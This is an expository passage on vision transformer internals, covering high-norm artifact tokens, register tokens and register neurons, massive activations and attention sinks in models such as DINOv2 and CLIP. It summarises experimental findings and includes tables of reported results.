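Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, returned to the conflict that motivated CaiT, but kept the class token in every block. They first measured the cosine similarity between the class token and the patches before and after each component of a DINOv2 ViT-L, averaged over 1,000 images and all blocks. Self-attention and the MLPs raised the similarity. The layer normalisation before attention lowered it to about zero, as expected for unrelated vectors, but lowered the similarity between patches only slightly. The drop also appeared in DeiT-III and in DINOv2 variants designed to prevent high-norm tokens, and in some models the similarity became negative. The drop was largest in the first blocks and near the end of the network.

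Layer normalisation can separate the two kinds of token even though it applies the same learned numbers to both. For dimension $k$ of a token it computes

$$y_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_k-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_k$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of that token's own values, and $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned. Marouani and colleagues found dimensions with large values in the patches and almost none in the class token, and the two kinds shared fewer large dimensions with depth. Take a class token $(3, 0, 3)$ and a patch $(0, 3, 3)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.5. If $\gamma$ shrinks the shared third dimension to a tenth, the similarity falls to 0.01 (ignoring $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$).

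Marouani and colleagues took this to mean that the network uses capacity to keep the tokens apart, and tested whether giving them separate weights would help. The tokens still attend to each other, and each passes through only one set of weights, so computation stays the same. The table shows results for a ViT-L trained with the DINOv2 method. Segmentation is the average overlap on three benchmarks, and depth is the average error on three others. "Norms" covers the normalisation layers and learned output scalings of all blocks, while the other changes apply to the first third of the blocks.

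| Separate weights for | Added parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 85.4% | 64.5% | 1.232 |
| Norms | 0.05% | 85.1% | 65.6% | 1.178 |
| Queries, keys and values | about 8% | 85.4% | 64.7% | 1.211 |
| Norms, queries, keys and values | 8% | 85.2% | 66.6% | 1.165 |
| Norms and all other layers | 33% | 85.3% | 66.1% | 1.174 |

The extra parameters alone don't explain the gain, since the version with 33% more parameters did worse on dense tasks than the one with 8% more. The location of the separate layers also matters. When the norms were separate throughout the network, separating all other layers in the first half gave 65.7% on segmentation, while doing so in the second half gave 64.5%, no better than the original. Marouani and colleagues suggest that early separation matters because the class token starts as a learned constant,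 very different from the patches.

The benefit varies with model size and training. The 8% version gained 2.2 points on the segmentation benchmark ADE20K with ViT-L, 1.1 with ViT-H and only 0.2 with ViT-B. Object detection became slightly worse with ViT-H, falling from 49.9 to 49.5. A supervised DeiT-III ViT-B gained 0.9 points on ADE20K, but the DeiT-III ViT-L did not benefit. In that model, segmentation on another benchmark peaked midway through training and then declined, which the paper attributes to the lack of a loss on individual patches.

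When trained with the DINOv2 method, CaiT's design reached 84.0% on ImageNet and 43.5% on ADE20K, against 85.3% and 45.7% for the standard design. In supervised training, adding the class token at a late layer had a small advantage, which did not carry over to self-distillation.

### When the attention map explains the output

In DINO, the class token's attention map in the last block often follows the outline of the main object, so it is tempting to read it as a map of what the output is based on. This works only if the final class token consists mostly of what it reads from the patches in that block. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this in DINOv2. In a model without register tokens, and leaving out the output matrix, the class token after the last attention layer is

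$$\mathbf{z}'_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}} A_{\text{cls},i}\,\mathbf{v}_i + A_{\text{cls},\text{cls}}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{cls}} + \mathbf{z}_{\text{cls}}$$

The map shows the weights in the first sum but not $\mathbf{z}_{\text{cls}}$, the state carried over from the previous block. In the Small, Base and Large models, the patch sum contributed substantially to the result, and the class token changed direction sharply at the last layer. In the giant model, the carried-over state was much longer than the patch sum and already close to the final output. That state also came from the patches originally, but the last map doesn't show which ones.

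Lappe and Giese then computed the output from the patch sum alone and used CKA to compare it with the full output. In the larger models, the two outputs differed in how they placed images relative to one another. Models with register tokens also differed by size. The patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly in the Small and Base versions, but poorly in the Large and giant ones, where registers supply much of the information. A last-block map is therefore a reasonable guide to which tokens shaped the output in DINOv2's smaller models, but not in its largest.

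Even in small models, the attention map can be misleading about pixels because patch tokens mix information with each other. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) suggests that this is why last-layer attention in DeiT-Tiny often assigned high relevance to background patches. CaiT has the same problem, even though its class token takes information from the patches only in the class-attention blocks, whose maps therefore show every such transfer. In a small CaiT, the first of these maps centred on the object and the second on the wider context.

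Other methods account for more of the computation. Gandelsman and colleagues add up, across all layers and heads, what each patch token contributes to CLIP's output, including the value vectors, and compare the result with a text description. The resulting maps segmented objects better than earlier methods that used CLIP without further training. The maps still assign each contribution to a token's position in the grid, and they leave out indirect effects.

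Vilas and colleagues tested which patches ViT-B/32 needs by deleting some of them. They ranked the patches by how much extra attention to each would strengthen the correct class in the class token, using gradients summed over all blocks and heads. Accuracy stayed the same or improved after they deleted up to 60% of the lowest-ranked patches. Linear probes on each token often identified the class better in the inner layers, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches the model needed.

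## Where high-norm patch tokens appear and what they contain

In many vision transformers, the brightest spots of the attention map fall on patches of empty background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced these spots to a small group of unusual patch tokens after LOST, an object-discovery method, performed poorly on several models. LOST uses a network's patch features to draw a box around an object without labels. With DINO, it finds an object correctly in 61.9% of the images in PASCAL VOC 2007. With a DINOv2 ViT-L, it scored only 35.3%, even though DINOv2 does well on dense tasks such as segmentation. It scored 38.8% with OpenCLIP and 11.7% with the supervised DeiT-III. The class token's attention maps had isolated peaks in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, but not in DINO.

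The patches at these peaks had very long output vectors. In DINOv2 ViT-giant, most patch tokens have a norm (vector length) between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceed 150, and these are roughly ten times as long as the others. Because the norms form two separate groups, Darcet and colleagues picked 150 by hand as a convenient cutoff, and they note that the cutoff can differ between models.

### Layers, models and training

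In DINOv2 ViT-giant, the high-norm tokens separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and they appear only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes from Tiny to giant, only Large, Huge and giant had them. Darcet and colleagues also found them in Base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so size is not the only condition. They could not fully determine which aspects of training are responsible.

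A large MAE had no artifacts. Darcet and colleagues suggest that this is because MAE's loss applies only to individual patches and doesn't require a summary of the whole image. DINO's loss does require one, yet DINO has no artifacts either, so a whole-image loss cannot be enough by itself to produce them. The DINO model whose norms they measured was a ViT-B, which may have been too small to develop them.

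In other models, too, high-norm tokens emerge about halfway through the network. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) tested how early the five patch tokens with the highest norms in the final block of SigLIP 2 B/16 could be identified. Choosing the five highest-norm tokens at block 3 found only 3.1% of them, compared with 1.1% by chance, while doing so at block 6 found 80%. A token's norm early in the network therefore poorly predicts whether it will become a high-norm token.

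### Which patches become high-norm tokens

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before attention had mixed them. The patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours, as patches of sky or plain wall are. High-norm tokens were also more common near the image border, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens had a high norm. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to photographers, who tend to put the object in the centre and leave background at the edges.

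Where high-norm tokens appear depends on the position embeddings as well as on what the patches show. In the official DINOv2 model, these tokens were concentrated in vertical stripes. To process small crops during training, the DINOv2 code shrank the 16 by 16 grid of position embeddings to 7 by 7 without smoothing. As a result, some columns of the grid received larger training updates than others, in a similar striped pattern. The stripes disappeared in models that Darcet and colleagues trained with smoothing.

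Which patches have high-norm tokens also depends on the rest of the image. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) takes two crops of the same photograph, offset diagonally by one patch, and compares the region they share. In CLIP, the high-norm tokens often moved to different patches in this region, although the pixels were identical. The paper also measures how far the class token's attention weight would have to move across the grid to turn one crop's attention map into the other's. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the average over 1,000 images was 4.4 patches for attention on high-norm tokens and 1.3 for attention on the others. This measure somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the attention on high-norm tokens is concentrated on a few patches, so losing one moves a large share of the weight. The shift changes both a patch's surroundings and its position embedding, so the experiment can't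 separate their effects.

Lu and colleagues showed that other patch tokens can replace a masked high-norm token. CLIP ViT-L/14 normally has two or three high-norm tokens among its 256 patch tokens. When they masked the most prominent one in the middle layers, another patch token developed a high norm and attracted attention instead. Masking that one produced another substitute, and the substitutes appeared in a roughly fixed order. (Lu and colleagues call the substitutes "artifact tokens", a different use of the word from the attention artifacts discussed here.) Patches that resemble their neighbours seem more likely to become high-norm tokens, but only a few of the many such patches in a uniform background do.

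### Position, pixels and image class

Darcet and colleagues then used linear probes to find out what DINOv2's high-norm tokens contain. One probe predicted a patch's position in the grid, and another reconstructed its pixels. The position probe was right for 41.7% of normal tokens, with an average error of 0.79 patches, and for 22.8% of high-norm tokens, with an average error of 5.09 patches. The reconstruction error was 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens. The reconstruction result is more striking, because high-norm tokens tend to come from uniform patches, which should be easier to reconstruct than detailed ones.

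Both results show that local information is harder to read from high-norm tokens, but they don't establish that it is gone. Darcet and colleagues describe a single probe for each task. If each probe was trained on all patch tokens, about 98% of its training examples had normal norms, and it may work badly on vectors with much larger norms even when they contain the same information. The 22.8% accuracy in predicting position is also far above chance, which is below 1% on a grid of hundreds of patches.

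The third test measured how well a classifier could predict an image's class from a single patch token, picked at random from either the image's normal tokens or its high-norm ones. Classifiers trained on high-norm tokens were more accurate on all 14 datasets tested, six of which are in the table.

| Dataset | Normal token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
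| Places205 (scenes) | 53.1% | 55.1% | 66.4% |
| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Cars (car models) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| CUB (bird species) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Caltech-101 (general objects) | 73.2% | 97.6% | 96.9% |

A classifier given one high-norm token identifies the model of an aircraft 79.1% of the time. A patch of empty sky contains no clue to the model, so a high-norm token there must have received that information from other tokens through attention. Normal tokens also receive information about the whole image, since a classifier given a random one correctly sorts 65.8% of ImageNet images into 1,000 classes. But they mostly lack the detail needed to tell similar aircraft, cars or birds apart.

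Later measurements on ImageNet found a larger gap between high-norm and ordinary patch tokens. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and got 84.5% accuracy from a high-norm token, 73.3% from a patch at the centre of the image and 85.6% from the class token. The central patch is a demanding comparison because it often shows the object. In this model, a single high-norm token is almost as good a summary of the image as the class token.

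### Whether the model uses them as storage

These results led Darcet and colleagues to hypothesise that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. Overwriting the token of a patch that resembles its neighbours would lose little information. When the researchers then trained models with register tokens to take over this role, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

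The three tests support only part of this account. They show where the high-norm tokens lie and what a linear classifier can read from them. They do not show that the model "retrieves" the stored information, meaning that later layers read it and depend on it, because none of the tests changes anything inside the network. Huang and Chang's shape-counting experiments showed that a probe can read information from a token even when the model does not use that information there.

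Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, dispute that the tokens hold any information about the image. They averaged the high-norm tokens of each image in CLIP and compared these averages across 1,000 images. The cosine similarities were all above 0.99, so the averages were nearly identical whatever the images showed. Removing the high-norm tokens from the input of LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives its images through CLIP, barely changed its average benchmark score (52.7 before and 52.8 after).

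High similarity doesn't rule out stored information, however. Suppose each high-norm token is the sum of a constant vector of length 10 and an image-specific vector of length 1, at right angles to the constant one and to those of other images. The cosine similarity between two such tokens is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2} \approx 0.990$$

even though their image-specific parts have nothing in common. A linear probe can ignore the constant part and classify from the rest. The result from LLaVA shows that the language model does not need these tokens, which is compatible with their holding information that other tokens also supply.

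*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which also examines vision transformers, offers evidence for such a constant part. In CLIP and DINOv2 ViT-L, a few activations in specific dimensions are far larger than all others, and their values barely change from image to image. Setting the two largest to zero in CLIP ViT-L lowered its ImageNet accuracy significantly, while setting them to their averages had almost no effect. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these activations being large, not on their varying with the image. The experiment does not show what the token's other dimensions contribute. DINOv2 models trained with registers present a stronger challenge to the storage account, because fixing all the registers at their average values in every layer changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

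Ro and colleagues separated the contents of CLIP's patch tokens with a sparse autoencoder and sorted its features by how much their locations changed when the crop moved by one patch. In ViT-L/14, the total activation of the unstable features averaged 172 on high-norm tokens and 3 on others. Removing these features from the patch tokens and training a new linear probe raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.8% to 81.3%. Removing the stable features lowered it to 78.3% and cut the segmentation score from 26.7% to 13.9%. In a version of the model for larger images, removing the stable features instead raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so what remained, including anything the autoencoder had missed, must have contained plenty of class information. These results suggest that the high-norm tokens hold information about the whole image, but that much of it is also available elsewhere.

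Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute the same contents to what they call lazy aggregation, in which global attention and training with whole-image labels let a model use irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the image's overall meaning. Background tokens should reveal the image's class under either account, so the classification test cannot distinguish between them.

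### Replications in smaller and hierarchical models

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on more models. They counted the 2% of each model's tokens with the highest norms as outliers, rather than choosing each cutoff by eye. This rule labels some tokens as outliers in every model, including DINOv2-S, which has no separate group of high-norm tokens. DINOv2-S therefore serves as a control, because differences that also appear there can't be due to such a group.

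In each cell of the table, the first number is for normal tokens and the second is for the 2% with the highest norms. The last column gives ImageNet accuracy from a single token. Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers, which merge patches into a coarser grid as the image passes through the network.

| Model | Position accuracy | Reconstruction error | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
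| DINOv2-giant | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| DINOv2-S (control) | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| DeiT-III-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVTv2-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

The classification result replicates well. Classification from the highest-norm tokens is better by 10 to 18 points in DINOv2-giant, DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B, but by only 1.4 points in the control. Pixel reconstruction from the highest-norm tokens is worse in all four non-hierarchical models, though by a much smaller margin in the control.

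The loss of position information is clear only in DINOv2-giant. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that the smaller models follow the same pattern, but their figures don't support this. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe identified the exact position more often for the highest-norm tokens than for normal ones, although its average error was larger (6.4 patches, against 3.9). In DeiT-III-M, the accuracies differed by half a percentage point. In both models, even normal tokens contain little position information, so there is little to lose. The control, which has no true high-norm tokens, still shows a gap of nine percentage points.

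The results on similarity to neighbours match those of Darcet and colleagues. In DINOv2-giant, outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in low-information areas. DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B behaved similarly, while the control showed the reverse.

High-norm tokens also occur in smaller models. OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, and its norms form two distinct groups. Whether DeiT-III-S has high-norm tokens depends on the definition. Most of its norms lie between 200 and 900, with a long tail up to about 1,400 and no gap, and its norm maps look noisy instead of showing a few bright points. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the model does have them and that registers reduce them only partly. Within the DINOv2 family, the original finding about size still holds, because DINOv2-B has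 a narrow, symmetric distribution of norms and clean maps.

Swin and PVT differ from the other models and from each other. In Swin, which restricts attention to small windows, the highest-norm tokens cluster on meaningful regions of the image instead of appearing at isolated points. These tokens are slightly better than normal tokens for both classification and pixel reconstruction. In PVTv2-b2, the norms do form two groups, but the high-norm patches are no more similar to their neighbours than normal patches are, and their tokens are worse for classification.

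Baxevanakis and colleagues point to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial information throughout the network, to explain the perfect position score for high-norm tokens in PVTv2-b2. But that would help all tokens, and the probe was right for only 37.8% of the normal ones. The final grid has just 49 positions, so the 2% of tokens with the highest norms amount to about one per image. If that token is nearly always in the same position, a probe can score 100% by recognising that its norm is high, and the result would be weak evidence of how PVT encodes position in general.

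### High norms and attention artifacts

Darcet and colleagues use "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. This causes little trouble in DINOv2-giant, where a map of the class token's attention looks almost the same as a map of token norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the two maps can differ in other models. DINOv2-L has some high-norm tokens, but its attention artifacts don't always coincide with them, and a patch that dominates the attention map can have an ordinary norm at the output. The evidence consists of example images, without a count of how often this happens.

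The architecture doesn't tie a token's norm to the attention it receives. Because of layer normalisation, a long vector has no automatic advantage in attention, and a token with an ordinary norm can attract a lot of attention if its vector points in the right direction. In the last block of DINOv2-S, Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens with unusually long keys but unusually short queries and values, and most of these tokens had ordinary norms at the output. In OpenCLIP-B, the tokens with high output norms had short queries, keys and values. The researchers found no pattern that held across models.

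High-norm tokens can also disturb some maps made from a network but not others. In OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues saw bright background spots when they ran LOST on the keys or queries, but not on the values. The value matrix apparently filters out whatever makes these tokens unusual, which would explain why LOST works about as well on OpenCLIP's values whether or not the model has high-norm tokens.

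In many models, high-norm tokens are also attention sinks, which attract attention from tokens across the image. *SinkPruner* (2026) compares attention maps with norm maps in the vision encoder of a multimodal language model, and in its examples the attention peaks consistently fall on high-norm tokens in repetitive parts of the image. But the main attention sink in the early layers of large vision transformers is the class token rather than a patch token, according to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026).

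## How high-norm tokens form and why attention goes to them

A token's vector grows only through what attention layers and MLPs add to the residual stream. Jiang and colleagues measured the largest patch-token norm after every attention layer and every MLP of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. This norm jumps at the MLP of layer 6. The largest attention weight from the class token to any patch jumps directly afterwards, so the tokens become long before they attract attention. In DINOv2 ViT-L/14, the same sequence starts at the MLP of layer 17.

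### Register neurons

An MLP in ViT-B expands each token into 3,072 numbers, called neurons, and then adds up one fixed vector per neuron, scaled by how active that neuron is:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{b} + \sum_n a_n(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_n$$

Here $a_n(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on token $\mathbf{x}$, and $\mathbf{w}_n$ is the vector it writes. A few very active neurons can therefore give a token a high norm. For each neuron in layer 6, Jiang and colleagues compared its average activation on the highest-norm patch token with that on a random ordinary patch token. Fewer than 10 neurons (fewer than 25 in DINOv2) were consistently very active on the highest-norm token. They call these register neurons. Activation maps showed that these neurons were active on all the high-norm patches and almost nowhere else in the image.

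Their detection algorithm runs $M$ images through the model. For each image $I_i$ it collects the set $O_i$ of patches whose output norm exceeds a threshold, and it scores every neuron $n$ in every layer $\ell$ up to a chosen depth by its average activation on those patches:

$$s_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(I_i,p)$$

The neurons with the highest scores are the register neurons. For OpenCLIP, the threshold is 75, the search stops at layer 5, just before the high-norm tokens appear, and the algorithm returns 10 neurons. For DINOv2, the threshold is 150, the search runs to layer 17, and the algorithm returns 45.

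A high score shows only that a neuron is active at high-norm tokens. To test whether these neurons cause them, Jiang and colleagues took each register neuron's highest activation on any token, copied it to a patch of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then became the high-norm token and drew the class token's attention, while the other patches stayed ordinary. By choosing several patches, they could also arrange high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart.

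The same edit on random neurons moved nothing, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' large activations, so the vectors $\mathbf{w}_n$ must matter too. In OpenCLIP, the register neurons' vectors have large entries in the same few dimensions, such as 408 and 579, while random neurons' vectors do not.

Moving a high-norm token onto a patch also erases what the patch contained. Writing a misleading word on an object often makes CLIP misclassify it. Jiang and colleagues moved high-norm tokens onto the text in about 1,000 images of this attack, and its success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text with its average colour gave 7.6%, so the overwritten word evidently did not reach the output by another route.

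### Test-time registers

The high norms can also be moved to a token outside the image. Jiang and colleagues appended a vector of zeros to the input and moved the register neurons' activations there, after which the patch tokens no longer had high norms. They call the added token a test-time register because, unlike an ordinary register token, it needs no training. The table shows the effect on DINOv2 ViT-L/14. The first three columns give results from linear probes, and the last gives the share of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which LOST located an object correctly.

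| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | NYUv2 depth error | LOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.3% | 48.2% | 0.387 | 32.2% |
| With a test-time register | 86.3% | 49.1% | 0.378 | 53.8% |
| Trained with registers | 86.7% | 49.1% | 0.382 | 56.2% |

The large gain is in object discovery, which depends on clean feature maps. But the object discovery method LOST barely improved with OpenCLIP (from 30.8% to 30.9%), whose value vectors already filter out the artifacts. Results were mixed when objects were segmented directly from OpenCLIP's attention maps: overlap rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, but pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. One added token is enough. When Jiang and colleagues spread the activations over five, the other tokens received nearly the same updates as with one (cosine similarity 0.985).

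Silencing the register neurons everywhere lowered the zero-shot accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from 71.3% to 55.6%. (Zero-shot classification compares an image's vector with the vectors of written class names, without further training.) When their activity was moved to a test-time register instead, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The model therefore depends on something that the high-norm tokens supply, but a token outside the image can supply it just as well.

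Sinks can also move in language models. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the first token usually attracts the most attention in Llama-2, but a later token becomes a sink if it is blocked from attending to any earlier token.

### How patches compete

Register neurons explain how a patch token gets a high norm, but not why this happens to one patch of sky and not the next. Lu and colleagues investigated this in CLIP ViT-L/14 (layers numbered 0 to 23). When they switched off attention in layers 9 to 12, the MLPs still produced tokens with very high norms, but some were tokens whose norms normally stay ordinary. When they switched off attention only in layers 11 and 12, the usual tokens became high-norm. Attention in layers 9 and 10 therefore determines which of the candidates already present by layer 8 become high-norm tokens, and the MLPs in layers 11 and 12 produce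 most of the increase in norm.

The choice appears to work by mutual suppression. In layers 9 and 10, the candidates' value vectors point partly against the other candidates' residual vectors, so a candidate's residual vector shrinks when it attends to another candidate. Lu and colleagues tested this by deleting the strongest candidate's contribution to all other tokens while leaving the attention weights unchanged, and the other candidates' residual vectors grew. In one version of the test, the strongest candidate could still attend to itself, so its own vector had its usual length and direction after layer 9. It was shorter than usual after layer 10, as expected if its enlarged competitors suppressed it more.

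How much the model depends on these tokens changes with depth. Replacing the candidates with nearby ordinary tokens before any have become high-norm does not hurt image retrieval, because other tokens take their place. Replacing them just after they have become high-norm hurts retrieval considerably if the potential substitutes are replaced too. In the final layers, the same replacement improves retrieval. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, it raised the share of captions for which the right image came first from 35.3% to 37.5%. Lu and colleagues suggest that by then the high-norm tokens only divert the class token's attention from more informative patches.

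### Massive activations as constant biases

Attention goes to these tokens because of how their length is distributed, not because of length alone, since layer normalisation brings every token to a standard scale before attention. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues, traces the length to a few individual numbers in the residual stream. The paper defines a massive activation as a number whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

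In the language model LLaMA2-7B, at most four of some 40,000 numbers in a layer's output qualified. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. CLIP ViT-L, as noted earlier, responds the same way to both edits.

Layer normalisation turns a massive activation into a nearly constant signal. Take a token of 768 numbers in which one is 500 and the rest are around 1 in size. The standard deviation is about $500/\sqrt{768} \approx 18$, so after normalisation the large number is about 28 and the others are about 0.06. Unless the learned scaling undoes this, the token's key and value depend almost entirely on the one large number, which barely varies from image to image. The model can then learn queries that match this key, because it is nearly the same in every image.

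Sun and colleagues split the output of an attention head at token $i$ into the part from the set $\mathcal{C}$ of tokens with massive activations and the part from all others:

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{C}} A_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j + \sum_{j\notin\mathcal{C}} A_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the first sum was almost identical for every token and very similar across texts. It works like a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever its input. If models develop massive activations because attention lacks such a constant, then supplying one should make them unnecessary. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, GPT-2, with an extra learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and value $\mathbf{v}'$ in every head, which belong to no token:

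$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\ \mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ \mathbf{v}'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

The model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations.

Jiang and colleagues applied a similar method to the vision transformer OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 without retraining it. For every head, they averaged the key and value of the test-time register over 1,000 images. They then silenced the register neurons and supplied these averages as $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$. Zero-shot accuracy rose back from 55.6% to 71.3%, and high-norm tokens disappeared from every layer. Since the averages are the same for every image, constant keys and values were enough to recover all of the lost accuracy.

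### Doing nothing and broadcasting

A sink token's constant value vector can have two different uses. If the vector is close to zero, a head can add almost nothing to a token by directing that token's attention to the sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation of sinks, since softmax does not let a head attend to nothing. If the vector is not small, the head adds the same vector to every token that attends to the sink. The attention maps look alike in both cases.

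*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, by Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, aims to distinguish the two uses. It calls the first "adaptive NOP", after the processor instruction for "no operation", and the second "broadcast". The first is adaptive because the same head can update some tokens and leave others alone.

Suppose that every token $i$ in some group gives the sink $s$ at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention. Write $\epsilon_i = 1 - A_{is}$ for the share that goes elsewhere, which is at most $\epsilon$. The head's output is then

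$$\mathbf{o}_i = (1-\epsilon_i)\,\mathbf{v}_s + \mathbf{r}_i, \qquad \mathbf{r}_i = \sum_{j\neq s}A_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$$

If no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, the remainder $\mathbf{r}_i$ is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ long. Now suppose that the head does almost nothing, so that $\lVert\mathbf{o}_i\rVert \le \delta$. Since $(1-\epsilon_i)\mathbf{v}_s = \mathbf{o}_i - \mathbf{r}_i$, the triangle inequality gives

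$$(1-\epsilon)\lVert\mathbf{v}_s\rVert \le \delta + \epsilon V_{\max}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\mathbf{v}_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $V_{\max}=10$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the sink's value vector has length at most $0.6/0.95 \approx 0.63$. A strong sink in a head that does nothing must therefore have a short value vector, because the few per cent of attention left for other tokens cannot cancel a long one. The bound is uninformative for weak sinks. At $\epsilon=0.5$, it allows a length of 10.2, which is more than $V_{\max}$.

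Broadcasting leaves a different trace. Collect the outputs of all tokens as the rows of a matrix $O$, and let $\mathbf{a}_s$ be the column of attention weights on the sink. Then

$$O = \mathbf{a}_s\mathbf{v}_s^\top + R$$

where each row of $R$ is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ long. Tokens that give the sink weights of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 receive $0.95\,\mathbf{v}_s$, $0.98\,\mathbf{v}_s$ and $0.99\,\mathbf{v}_s$, plus something small. All updates lie nearly on one line, so the matrix has a stable rank close to 1. This does not make the tokens collapse into one, because adding the same vector to all of them leaves the differences between them unchanged.

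### Sinks in two artificial tasks

Fesser and colleagues trained tiny transformers on tasks that call for each behaviour. In the first task, a single attention head had to leave some of 32 random tokens unchanged and update the rest. After training, the tokens to be left unchanged gave 99.3% of their attention to one dedicated token, the sink, while the others gave it 1.2%. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for an ordinary token's. Setting that vector to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary one raised the error to 0.500. Preventing the tokens from attending to the sink raised the error to 0.144, because their attention then had to go to tokens whose value vectors were not close to zero.

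The head must also direct the right tokens to the sink. In the paper's simplified construction, the sink's attention score is

$$S_{is} = \frac{\lambda_i\,\sigma\,\gamma_s}{\sqrt{D_h}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly token $i$ has the feature that calls for no update, $\sigma$ is the strength of the combined query and key matrices along that feature, and $\gamma_s$ is the size of the sink's vector along it. Training can raise the score through $\sigma$ or through $\gamma_s$, and the second route is a possible reason for massive activations. In a standard ViT, layer normalisation limits the total length of the sink's vector, but a massive activation still helps by concentrating that length in one direction.

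In the second task, a two-layer transformer had to pick out one token by its contents and add a rotated copy of it to every token. In the second layer, the chosen token received 96.7% of the attention on average. When Fesser and colleagues replaced its value in that layer with the corresponding value from another sequence, every token's output shifted towards the correct output for that other sequence. The error against that output fell from 1.914 to 0.230, while inserting an ordinary value from the other sequence raised it to 2.123. The sink therefore distributed information specific to the input, as the task required.

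### Both kinds in trained vision transformers

For each sink in DINOv2-giant, Fesser and colleagues then measured the length of its value vector relative to others in the head, and the stable rank of the head's update. The sinks formed two clusters. Those in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, as expected for heads that do nothing. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length, and their heads' updates had a stable rank close to 1, as expected for broadcasting. The same two clusters appeared in OpenAI's large CLIP model.

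Only some heads have sinks. In DINOv2-L, certain heads formed one for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never did. In the version of DINOv2-giant with register tokens, the registers took over most of the sinks' attention, but they fell into the same two clusters, and most were the do-nothing kind.

These measurements are correlational, so Fesser and colleagues also edited sinks in pretrained models and recorded how much the final patch tokens changed. They kept the attention weights fixed except when removing attention to the sink.

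| Edit | Do-nothing sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little change | Much less than with an ordinary value |
| Use the sink value from another image | Little change | Much less than with an ordinary value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Larger change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Larger change | Large change |

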